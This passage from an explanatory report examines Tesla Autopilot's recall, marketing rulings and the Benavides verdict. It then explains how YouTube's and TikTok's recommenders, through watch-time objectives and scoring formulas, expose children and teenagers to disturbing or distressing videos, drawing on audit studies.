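NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes five changes Tesla made to Autopilot. Tesla enlarged the text of the warnings and, on the Model 3 and Model Y, moved them higher on the screen, closer to the driver's line of sight. It tightened the checks on drivers just after they switched Autopilot on, and again when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs away from highways. Tesla calls it a strikeout when a driver ignores warnings until Autopilot shuts itself off. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera,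 the driver would lose Autopilot for a week. The fifth change addressed mode confusion. Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. In that setting, an accidental override would also switch off cruise control, so the car would slow and the driver would notice.

After the update, drivers could still use Autopilot on roads other than the highways Tesla intended it for, though they faced stricter checks near junctions.

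On April 25, 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query to find out whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six involved low traction and five followed an accidental override, so all three problems still occurred in some form.

It is harder to say whether the problems had become rarer. NHTSA had put 216 crashes into the three groups in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month. There were 20 in the four and a half months after the recall, or between four and five a month. The drop could be a sign that the update helped. But the later count was preliminary and excluded cars still waiting for the update, and neither figure can be converted to a rate per mile without knowing the miles driven.

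When NHTSA's engineers tested cars with the cabin camera covered, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The recall may have done little, then, for cars without a camera or for drivers who taped over it. The single-pull setting was also off by default in cars already on the road that received the update, and drivers could change it back, even while moving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the sensitivity of one of the new checks after releasing it, and why separate updates to prevent skidding on wet roads and crashes in turning lanes were not part of the recall.

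Tesla had remedied 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or almost 99 percent, by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). A car counts as remedied once it has the update, whether or not its driver pays more attention. No closing notice for the query seems to be public as of early December 2026, so it is apparently still open after more than two and a half years.

### The name "Autopilot"

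California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, took action against Tesla over its advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's website used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), no Tesla with these features could drive itself, then or later.

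An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found the names misleading. The judge said Tesla was "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026) and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. On December 16, 2025, the DMV adopted the findings but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before suspending its dealer licence.

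Tesla complied by dropping the term from its California marketing and kept both licences, as the California DMV announced on February 17 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla also went further than the order required. It removed Autosteer from new cars in North America and stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product, changes that the news aggregator Ground News dates to January 2026. InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* attributes the decision at least partly to the California ruling. Crashes involving cars Tesla had already sold continued.

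The ruling concerned advertising, and the DMV did not have to show that the name had caused a crash. How much the name affects drivers is uncertain. The Culver City driver told the NTSB that "Autopilot" was an inaccurate name because the car did not fully drive itself. He understood the system's limits but stopped watching the road anyway. He seems to have trusted the system because he had used it for six months and considered it reliable, and a more modest name would not have changed that experience.

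### The Key Largo crash

The most important court case so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his 2019 Model S about 100 miles home from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Autopilot was on when he dropped his phone on a two-lane road in Key Largo and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side of a T-junction. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

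McGee's foot was on the accelerator. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (June 2025), this raised the car's speed to 62 mph and temporarily overrode the cruise control's limit, while some other Autopilot functions kept working. The two sides disagreed about which ones, including whether the car could still brake by itself.

The case-summary service Quimbee reports that the car had detected the stop sign, the parked Tahoe and one of the two people, but neither warned McGee nor braked. This counted against Tesla.

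Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the plaintiffs argue that the design was defective and the warnings inadequate, and seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. She wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximise profit (Fortune, 2025).

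The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They also argued that the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people. Tesla blamed McGee alone.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to the widely quoted $243 million. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune (2025).

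The verdict was the first by a federal jury on a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Judge Bloom upheld it in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals.

### The arguments on appeal

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It said carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". The plaintiffs agree that McGee was at fault, but argue that he looked for his phone because he trusted Autopilot to stop for obstacles, and that Tesla could have foreseen drivers doing this. The jury split the blame between McGee and Tesla.

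Tesla has a stronger argument on timing. Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the manufacturer made the product, so later improvements don't count. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, says the plaintiffs' three features were not customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash.

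This argument has weaknesses for two of the features. General Motors' Super Cruise, on sale since 2017, already monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped freeways. That same year, the NTSB asked Tesla for a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. Autopilot already took the type of road into account when it timed its warnings, at least in the Culver City car, so Tesla's engineers could have restricted it by road type. But a feature isn't customary just because one competitor offers it, and the jury had to decide whether a car without it was unreasonably dangerous, not whether a better design existed.

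The Chamber has a better case on braking for obstacles outside the lane. A car that braked for everything beside the road would often brake for nothing, and the driver behind might not react in time. Drivers also reasonably expect a car to obey the accelerator, and a system that overruled them could cause other crashes. In a later crash in Texas, a Model 3 ploughed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that its driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, as Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports, but they have not yet proved the charge.

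Tesla also says it gave extensive warnings and had no duty to give more. The Chamber agrees, and calls it nonsensical to demand a warning that distracted driving can kill. But the danger was less obvious if drivers believed the car would compensate for their inattention, and the plaintiffs say Tesla's marketing encouraged that belief.

Tesla objects to some of what the jury heard, including statements by Elon Musk, details of other accidents and evidence about how it handled the crash data. An independent researcher recovered data from the crash that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026).

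The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict, because Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or of gross negligence comparable to criminal manslaughter. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm and policy centre that campaigns for free enterprise, argues that a company that followed industry standards and kept improving its warnings can't meet that description. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, says Autopilot was defective and Tesla released it too early, according to Insurance Journal.

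The size of the punitive award is also in dispute. It is nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the whole judgment reversed, but say that even if it stands, Florida law caps punitive damages at three times compensation. That would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The Foundation argues that the constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensation, which would reduce the bill to about $85 million. The appeals court could therefore agree with the jury about Tesla's responsibility and still remove much of the award.

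### Is Autopilot safer per mile?

Tesla's broader defence, which it gave to Fortune in 2019 citing billions of miles of driving, is that drivers crash less often with Autopilot than without it. This could be true, since a machine that never gets tired might prevent many ordinary collisions while failing to prevent a few unusual ones. But it would not answer NHTSA's criticism, because a system can reduce crashes overall and still cause some that better monitoring would have avoided.

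Tesla's published figures can't establish the claim. For its own cars, the company generally counts crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fired. The statistician Mendel Singer testified in the Benavides trial that for other makers' cars, Tesla used police-reported crashes, whether or not such a device fired (*Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial*). Since airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, this method would make Teslas look five to six times safer even if they were only as safe as other cars. Singer said he knew of no independent study in which anyone had checked Tesla's raw data.

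Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven by hand avoids that mismatch, since Tesla counts both in the same way. But people use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians and crashes per mile are fewer. Suppose that Autopilot has no effect on safety at all, and that any Tesla has 0.25 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1 on other roads. If 90 percent of Autopilot miles are on freeways, its rate is

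0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325.

If only 30 percent of the miles driven by hand are on freeways, the rate for those is

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775.

Autopilot appears more than twice as safe, even though we assumed it makes no difference. The shares and rates are invented, but any fair comparison has to separate the types of road. It should also separate good weather from bad, since drivers may take over in difficult conditions.

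Some crashes are also missing from the data. A Tesla can send a crash report only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no report from the car. In its May 2024 letter, the agency asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without Autopilot, before and after the recall. No analysis of Tesla's answer seems to be public.

Outsiders might be able to calculate crash rates themselves from federal crash records, but these are often incomplete where it matters. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which a 2024 Model Y left Interstate 35 in Missouri. Tesla's filing with the regulator confirmed that driver assistance was on but had redactions. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported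 on more such filings and raised the same difficulty. Records that don't distinguish Autopilot from Full Self-Driving are of little use for calculating either system's crash rate.

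## YouTube: how recommendations led small children to disturbing videos

When a two-year-old watches YouTube on a tablet, what plays next depends largely on YouTube's recommender. In 2021 YouTube reported that recommendations led to more viewing than searches or channel subscriptions did. Unlike a Tesla driver, who has agreed to supervise the car, a child this young can't supervise the recommender, and the parent may be busy cooking dinner.

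YouTube wrote in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* that its main site "has never been for kids under 13". It created the YouTube Kids app for small children in 2015, but many parents let them watch the main site anyway, often on the parent's account.

### How YouTube selects and ranks videos

YouTube has far too many videos for software to assess each one in detail whenever somebody opens the app. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes how Google's engineers divided the work at the time. One neural network selected candidates from the whole collection, and another ranked them. According to The Morning Paper's 2016 summary of the paper, the first network narrowed millions of videos to a few hundred.

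The selecting network predicted which video a person would watch next. It turned the person's viewing history, searches, location and demographic details into a list of numbers, *u*. Each video *i* had a list of its own, *v*ᵢ. The predicted probability that the person would watch video *i* next was

P(*i*) = e^(*u*·*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*u*·*v*ⱼ),

where *u*·*v*ᵢ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The sum underneath runs over all the videos, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and a child's is (2, 0). A *Peppa Pig* episode with the list (1.5, 0.2) gets 3 and a news report with (0.1, 2) gets 0.2, which makes the episode about 16 times as likely to be the child's next video.

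Training set the numbers, without engineers deciding what they meant, and gave two videos similar lists if similar people watched them. If toddlers often watched a crude imitation of *Peppa Pig* after real episodes, the imitation would end up with nearly the same list and become a candidate to recommend to every child who liked the original. The engineers also corrected the model's bias towards older videos, because viewers preferred new ones. An imitation could therefore reach viewers soon after its upload, possibly before anybody at YouTube had looked at it.

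### Watch time as the objective

The ranking network had only a few hundred videos to score, so it could use far more detail about each one. The engineers had it rank videos by expected watch time instead of clicks, because ranking by clicks "often promotes deceptive videos that the user does not complete".

They adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict minutes. Suppose YouTube shows videos *N* times and viewers click *k* times. Ordinary logistic regression estimates the odds of a click, *k*/(*N* − *k*). The engineers instead gave each click a weight equal to the time the person then spent watching, *T*, and each showing without a click a weight of 1. The model therefore learned

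odds = (*T*₁ + *T*₂ + … + *T*ₖ) / (*N* − *k*).

The rest of the derivation is in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022). Let *E* be the average watch time per showing, which is all the watch time divided by *N*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *N* gives

odds = *E* / (1 − *k*/*N*).

Viewers clicked on about one in every hundred videos YouTube showed them, so the denominator was about 0.99 and the odds were almost equal to *E*.

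Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each. A misleading one gets 30 clicks of half a minute each, or 15 minutes of viewing. An honest one gets 10 clicks of six minutes each, or 60 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video well ahead. The weighted odds are 15/970, or 0.015, for the misleading video and 60/990, or 0.061, for the honest one, so ranking by them puts the honest video ahead by about four to one.

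The approximation works only when clicks are rare. In feeds that play videos automatically, such as those of TikTok and the Chinese app Kuaishou, there may be no click to count. Researchers working with Kuaishou's data instead counted a view as a click if it lasted long enough, as about 40 percent did. At that rate, the odds overstate expected watch time by about two-thirds (1/0.6 ≈ 1.67) unless engineers correct for it. YouTube's autoplay can also start a video without anyone choosing it, and the company does not seem to have published how its 2016 model treated such views.

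A more serious weakness of this proxy is that it scores ten minutes of viewing the same whether a child is learning to count or is frightened but keeps staring. It can also unfairly favour long videos, because people may watch more minutes of them even when they like them less.

### What YouTube reports having added

YouTube says it began using watch time in its recommendations in 2012, and that views immediately fell by 20 percent. It later decided that not all watch time was equally valuable. It now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most viewers never answer, so a model predicts their ratings. The system also uses likes, dislikes and shares.

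YouTube uses separate classifiers to limit some material regardless of its watch time. It says the first of these, for racy or violent videos, dates from 2011. In 2019 it began demoting "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Americans' watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to fell by 70 percent. The company also reports that total watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months after it demoted salacious, tabloid-style videos. If so, showing people better videos does not always reduce watch time, at least for adults.

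Google's researchers have changed the ranking itself as well. Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, describe a system that balances several competing objectives. It also corrects for bias in viewers' feedback, which arises, for example, when people click on the top video partly because it is at the top. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, rank videos for long-term satisfaction, using the score

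*p*_click / (*p*_click + *p*_leave) × lift.

Here *p*_click is the probability that the person clicks on the video after looking at it, and *p*_leave is the probability that they leave the page. The lift is the extra satisfaction the model predicts, now and on later visits, if the person clicks instead of leaving. In live tests, a simplified version raised YouTube's satisfaction measure by 0.21 percent, and a better model of clicking added 0.66 percent.

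YouTube now uses a language model to help select videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini adapted to generate codes for the videos a person is likely to watch next, which YouTube uses in several main parts of its service. For long videos, 95 percent of what the new model showed was spread across 2.6 times as many different videos as with the older model. For Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos, it was 13 times as many. Viewers can find more obscure videos this way, but an unknown channel also has a better chance of reaching a child. No results for children's videos seem to be public.

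In September 2026 the trade publication PPC Land reported on an interview with Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery. He described the recommendation system's objective as long-term value for the viewer, which YouTube judges by whether people come back and feel satisfied. He said no single metric was enough and that each signal's weight varies by person, device and moment. He gave no data to support this.

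This scheme works poorly for small children. A two-year-old does not fill in surveys and rarely presses "dislike" on purpose. When a child uses a parent's account, the ratings come from the parent even though the child does much of the watching. A child who demands the tablet every day also looks like a satisfied viewer.

### Elsagate

The 2017 scandal over imitation cartoons became known as Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues, 2019) describes videos in which Elsa, Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse and other familiar characters appear in violent or sexual scenes, usually behind an innocent preview picture. Such videos had been on YouTube since 2016 and had hundreds of thousands of views.

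Video makers and the recommender could reinforce each other without anyone at YouTube intending it. A maker gave a video the title and tags of a popular cartoon, so that it appeared in searches and beside real episodes. A small child recognised a character and tapped on the video, or autoplay started it. The child was unlikely to stop it, so its watch time grew and the recommender showed it to more children. YouTube shares advertising revenue with makers, so more views could earn the maker more money. The maker could see which characters drew an audience and make more videos with them, and other makers could do the same.

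There is good evidence that makers of disturbing videos copied keywords from suitable ones. Papadamou and colleagues collected videos using search terms and channels that people on an online forum had linked to Elsagate. Of the videos with "spiderman" in the title, 82.6 percent were disturbing, as were 78.6 percent of those with "peppa". The forum's users were looking for disturbing videos, so these figures do not describe *Peppa Pig* videos in general. Suitable videos used the same names and tags, so neither a parent nor a program could reliably identify the disturbing ones by title.

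How much the makers benefited from the recommender is less certain. In the same collection, suitable videos had substantially more views than disturbing ones, so the recommender does not seem to have favored violence as such. Even without that advantage, an imitation that attracted 1 percent of a hugely popular cartoon's audience could be profitable. Papadamou and colleagues call the makers only "potentially profit-driven", and nobody has published what the makers earned. Some may have made the videos as a cruel joke.

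### How easily a toddler could reach such a video

Papadamou and colleagues also measured how likely a child was to come across these videos. They started with 12,097 videos, found through two forums (one about Elsagate and one about ordinary cartoons), random selection and lists of popular videos. From each video, they followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which added more than 844,000 videos.

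Two of the researchers and one of 76 students reviewed each of about 5,000 videos. They labeled a video "suitable" if it was right for children aged one to five, and "disturbing" if it targeted that age group but contained things like sexual hints, child abuse or frightening scenes. Adult material aimed at adults was "restricted", and harmless videos of no interest to toddlers were "irrelevant". The researchers dropped the 4 percent of videos that got a different label from each reviewer, which left 4,797, of which 929 were disturbing. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, at 0.60 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

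A video aimed at toddlers counted as disturbing if it deserved a rating above G, the mildest American film rating. This was a strict standard, since *Frozen* is rated PG, one step above G.

The researchers then trained a classifier on each video's title, tags, preview picture and statistics. It picked the right one of four labels only 64 percent of the time, so they merged the labels into "appropriate" and "inappropriate", which raised its accuracy to 84.3 percent. That is only 12.4 percentage points better than calling every video appropriate, which would have been right 71.9 percent of the time.

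To imitate a toddler, the researchers searched YouTube for a term, picked one of the top ten results at random and then followed random recommendations for ten steps. They did this 100 times for each term. When they used Elsagate search terms with the inappropriate words removed, 3.5 percent of the runs included at least one inappropriate video. For other search terms related to children's videos, the figure was 1.3 percent. The often-quoted 3.5 percent therefore applies to searches for characters that makers of Elsagate videos had targeted, not to searches for ordinary cartoons.

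Most of the inappropriate videos appeared at the start of a walk. For *Peppa Pig* searches, the figure was 2.3 percent at the first step and only 2.9 percent after all ten, which does not fit the popular image of a child drifting steadily towards worse material. The recommendations around the Elsagate videos show a similar pattern. About 0.6 percent of the recommendations shown beside appropriate videos led to an inappropriate one. Beside inappropriate videos the share was 3.3 percent, and the rest led back to something appropriate.

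On the other hand, the classifier probably missed many disturbing videos. The researchers checked all 338 videos it had flagged during the walks and confirmed 84.6 percent, or about 286, as disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 it had labeled appropriate and found that 1.6 percent, about five, were disturbing too. If that sample is typical, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos, ten times as many as it found. Because this estimate rests on only five videos, the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,000 to 7,000. Even 1,000 would mean that the 3.5 percent figure is probably too low by the researchers' own strict standard.

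YouTube was slow to remove the videos. By May 10, 2019, an average of 942 days after upload, about a fifth of the videos the reviewers had labelled disturbing were gone. Nearly 10 percent of the suitable videos had also disappeared, so uploaders had probably deleted some of the disturbing ones themselves. Papadamou and colleagues suspected that YouTube relied heavily on viewers to report bad videos, which toddlers can't do.

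### From one session to two hundred

A chance of 3.5 percent sounds small, but children watch often. If each session carries the same risk and the sessions are independent, the chance of meeting at least one inappropriate video in *n* sessions is

1 − (1 − 0.035)ⁿ.

| Search terms at the start | 1 session | 20 sessions | 200 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsagate terms without inappropriate words | 3.5% | 51% | over 99% |
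| Other children's terms | 1.3% | 23% | 93% |

The assumption that sessions are independent may be badly wrong, because some children are at more risk than others. Suppose that one child in ten has a 35 percent chance of seeing an inappropriate video in each session and the rest have no chance, perhaps because their parents choose every video. The average is still 3.5 percent. But after 200 sessions, practically every child at risk would have seen an inappropriate video, which is about 10 percent of all children instead of the 99 percent calculated by assuming independence.

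One child's sessions also affect each other. Many toddlers rewatch the same few videos, which makes them less likely to come across something new, but a child who has watched one imitation may be shown more. A parent who notices the imitations may take the tablet away. Real children also tap on pictures that attract them, while the simulation picked videos at random. The simulation used the main YouTube site as it was around 2019, and the researchers could not test YouTube Kids because YouTube offers no automated access to it.

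### Home videos of children

In 2019 researchers at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center found a different problem with YouTube's recommender. It grouped together innocent home videos that families had posted of their children, and offered them to people who had been watching sexual content or similar videos of children. One mother's video of her daughter playing had 400,000 views within days, according to MIT Technology Review's *YouTube’s algorithm makes it easy for pedophiles to find more videos*, which summarised the New York Times report on the finding.

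A recommender that learns from who watches what can group videos of children together without any information about why people watch them. It treats two videos as related if the same people watch both. A classifier that checks each video separately would not flag a child playing as a violation. The harm came from grouping the videos and from the audience they reached, so YouTube could reduce it only by changing what it recommended or to whom.

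YouTube responded on June 3, 2019, according to The Star's *YouTube bans kids from livestreaming video unless accompanied by an adult* (2019). The company said it had limited recommendations of videos showing "minors in risky situations" and had already applied the change to tens of millions of videos. It had also disabled comments on tens of millions of videos featuring minors, and now barred younger children from livestreaming without an adult. It said the vast majority of videos featuring minors broke no rules.

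YouTube refused to stop recommending videos of children altogether, because that would hurt families who make a living from their channels. MIT Technology Review concluded that YouTube had given more weight to the risk of upsetting these creators than to the benefit of not helping paedophiles. YouTube's choice is easier to defend if its classifier reliably recognises the videos at risk, but the company published no error rates. YouTube wrote in 2021 that it had begun removing videos of minors in risky situations from recommendations in 2016. If so, the earlier system missed many of them for three years, or covered a narrower category.

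### Gun videos for young gamers

YouTube can also show older children material they did not look for. In November 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, an American group that investigates technology companies, set up accounts for four fictional boys, two aged nine and two aged fourteen. The group first played at least 100 videos of people playing video games on each account. The games included Roblox and Lego Star Wars for the younger boys and were mainly shooting games for the older boys. The group then recorded YouTube's home page recommendations for 30 days, watching some of them on one account of each age and none on the other.

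| Age given for the account | Real-gun videos if it watched recommendations | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 382 | 34 |
| 14 | 1,325 | 172 |

The Tech Transparency Project's *YouTube Leads Young Gamers to Videos of Guns, School Shootings* describes scenes of school shootings and a lesson in converting a handgun to automatic fire, which YouTube's rules prohibit. YouTube later removed the lesson, but within two weeks its maker had posted a similar one that carried advertising. The accounts also received a film about the youth of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. YouTube's own film channel had labeled it PG, although it is rated R, which means under-17s need an adult with them.

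The large difference between the accounts shows how quickly the recommender responds to what someone watches, but not what a typical nine-year-old sees. An adult chose which recommendations to watch, and each combination of age and behaviour had only one account, so chance may explain part of the gap. The counts also include repeats, such as a video of a rifle firing at a replica skull that came up 22 times for one account.

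Google had told the US Supreme Court that since 2019 its algorithms had not shown borderline videos that "even come close to violating YouTube's policies". The handgun lesson disproves that as an absolute claim, though a system that mostly works could still produce a few violations among billions of recommendations. YouTube also limits how often it repeats certain topics to teenagers and slightly younger children, including intimidation and fights without physical contact.

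### AI-generated nursery rhymes

Papadamou and colleagues warned in 2019 that automated production would make the problem worse. By 2026, people could make an animated song very quickly with AI tools. The New York Times reviewed more than 1,000 videos that YouTube had recommended to young children. Its report, reprinted in The Star as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, describes a version of "Old MacDonald" in which a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. Many of the channels called themselves educational.

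The reporters watched popular children's channels and then scrolled through Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a video from the channel CoComelon, more than 40 percent of the Shorts appeared to contain AI-generated images. The reporters identified these images using YouTube's labels, visible errors and detection software, which can be wrong. The report gives no average for the other sessions.

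Most of these videos are strange rather than violent, so their harm is harder to establish than Elsagate's. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, called them "just attention capture" and worried that the most fantastical ones would overload a small child's mind. Other experts said Shorts move too fast and have too little story for children under five to learn from. Few studies have examined how short videos affect small children, and none that the report cites measured the effect of AI-made ones. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who now makes such videos full-time, replied that children's television had always relied on visual effects.

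The newspaper sent YouTube five channels as examples. YouTube barred all five from earning advertising revenue and from appearing in YouTube Kids. It also removed three realistic AI videos from the Kids app after the reporters pointed them out. A spokesman said that makers must disclose AI use in content a viewer could mistake for reality, but the reporters found that many had not done so. Animated videos do not need a label.

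Unlike deleting individual videos, cutting off revenue weakens the makers' motive for producing them. But YouTube acted on channels that journalists had found by hand, and a maker who loses one channel can easily start another.

### How far test accounts resemble real children

Most of this evidence comes from simulated viewers, and researchers usually give them narrower tastes than real viewers have. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), for example, each simulated user first watched many videos on one assigned topic. A real child's history may also include a sibling's football clips and a parent's recipes, which dilute any single interest. Liu and colleagues studied buttons such as "Not interested", which a toddler who can't read is unlikely to use.

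Research on adults suggests that simulated viewers can exaggerate what real people see. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of more than 1,100 Americans and found that YouTube seldom recommended extremist channels to people who did not already follow any. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) built accounts that copied real people's viewing histories, then had some of them follow only the recommendations. On average, those accounts watched less partisan material than the people they were based on. YouTube cited earlier research of this kind in 2021 when it denied steering viewers towards extreme content.

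These studies concern politics, and their subjects were adults who mostly watched what they had already chosen to watch. A three-year-old has no such settled preferences and can't tell a real *Peppa Pig* episode from an imitation by its title. The results are a good reason to distrust exact percentages from test accounts, but they are only weak evidence that small children are safe.

A better study would track what a large number of real children watch, with their parents' consent, and have people rate the videos. YouTube could do much of this itself, because it has a stated age and a viewing history for children whose accounts are linked to a parent's. It could publish how much of those children's watch time went to videos that it later removed or restricted.

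## TikTok: how a feed that learns from seconds of viewing reaches teenagers

On YouTube's main site, a child usually picks the first video, even if autoplay takes over afterwards. TikTok's app instead opens on the For You feed, which starts playing short videos right away, and the viewer swipes to move to the next one. Users must state an age of at least 13 to open an ordinary account, so most complaints concern teenagers and videos about self-harm, eating disorders and despair.

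### How seconds of viewing become a signal

TikTok gets information about viewers when they swipe away after one second, pause a video or let it play twice. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls these implicit signals, as opposed to explicit ones such as pressing "like". Short videos produce implicit signals quickly. In half an hour, a viewer can react to 120 fifteen-second videos, compared with three ten-minute ones. The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to research by Zannettou and colleagues cited in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025).

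In 2021 The Wall Street Journal ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts with interests such as yoga and forestry. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that TikTok identified most of the interests in under two hours. The reporters concluded that the app gave most weight to viewing time, repeat viewings and pauses.

Kaplan and colleagues used the mobile app to measure the effect. For each of three topics, they used an account to search for the topic and watch 25 videos about it. They then went through 200 videos in the account's feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. On a comparison account, they skipped every video.

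| Topic | Share of the feed after showing interest | Share for the comparison account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% |

TikTok probably uses a standard recommender. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it does, and that the app's design makes the difference. Viewers don't consciously choose each video, so one they would never click on can do well if they watch it when it appears. They can also dismiss a bad recommendation with a swipe, so TikTok can keep trying new topics on them. A teenager may therefore see a first video about hopelessness without looking for one.

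### The scoring formula

In December 2021 The New York Times described an internal document in which TikTok's engineers explained the feed to non-technical colleagues. An employee had leaked it out of concern about content that could encourage self-harm, and TikTok confirmed that it was genuine. The document gives each video a score for each user:

score = P_like × V_like + P_comment × V_comment + E_playtime × V_playtime + P_play × V_play.

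The newspaper did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers a plausible reading, in which P is the predicted probability that the person will like, comment on or play the video, E is the expected playing time, and each V is the value TikTok places on the corresponding action. The videos with the highest scores go into the feed.

Suppose TikTok gives a video 10 points for a like, 20 for a comment, 1 for a play and 1 for each second watched. It could show a fourteen-year-old girl who has been feeling low either a clip of a dog or a video about feeling worthless. She would enjoy the dog clip and might well press "like", but would soon move on. The video about feeling worthless would upset her, and she would be unlikely to press "like", but she would watch it to the end and perhaps again.

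| | Dog | Feeling worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 20% | 3% |
| Probability of a comment | 1% | 2% |
| Expected playing time | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Probability of a play | 90% | 90% |
| Score | 2 + 0.2 + 8 + 0.9 = 11.1 | 0.3 + 0.4 + 20 + 0.9 = 21.6 |

The distressing video scores almost twice as high. For the dog video to rank first, TikTok would have to value a like at more than 72 seconds of viewing instead of 10. All these numbers are invented, and TikTok's real weights are not public. According to Gizmodo, the document describes the equation as "highly simplified".

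The feed can produce this result without anyone at TikTok intending it. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist who has studied the feed, told the University of Washington (2024) that no one is writing code to target a person vulnerable to an eating disorder, because the algorithm "is just making predictions from a bunch of data". But TikTok chose what to predict and how much each prediction counts. The document names two closely related aims, "retention" (people coming back) and "time spent". Both are proxies for enjoyment, like YouTube's watch time, but they also rise when a girl can't look away from upsetting videos.

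The document also suggests lowering the score of videos in a category the user has already watched that day. TikTok's engineers therefore had a way to break up repetitive material in 2021, although its stated purpose was to prevent boredom.

### What the test accounts received

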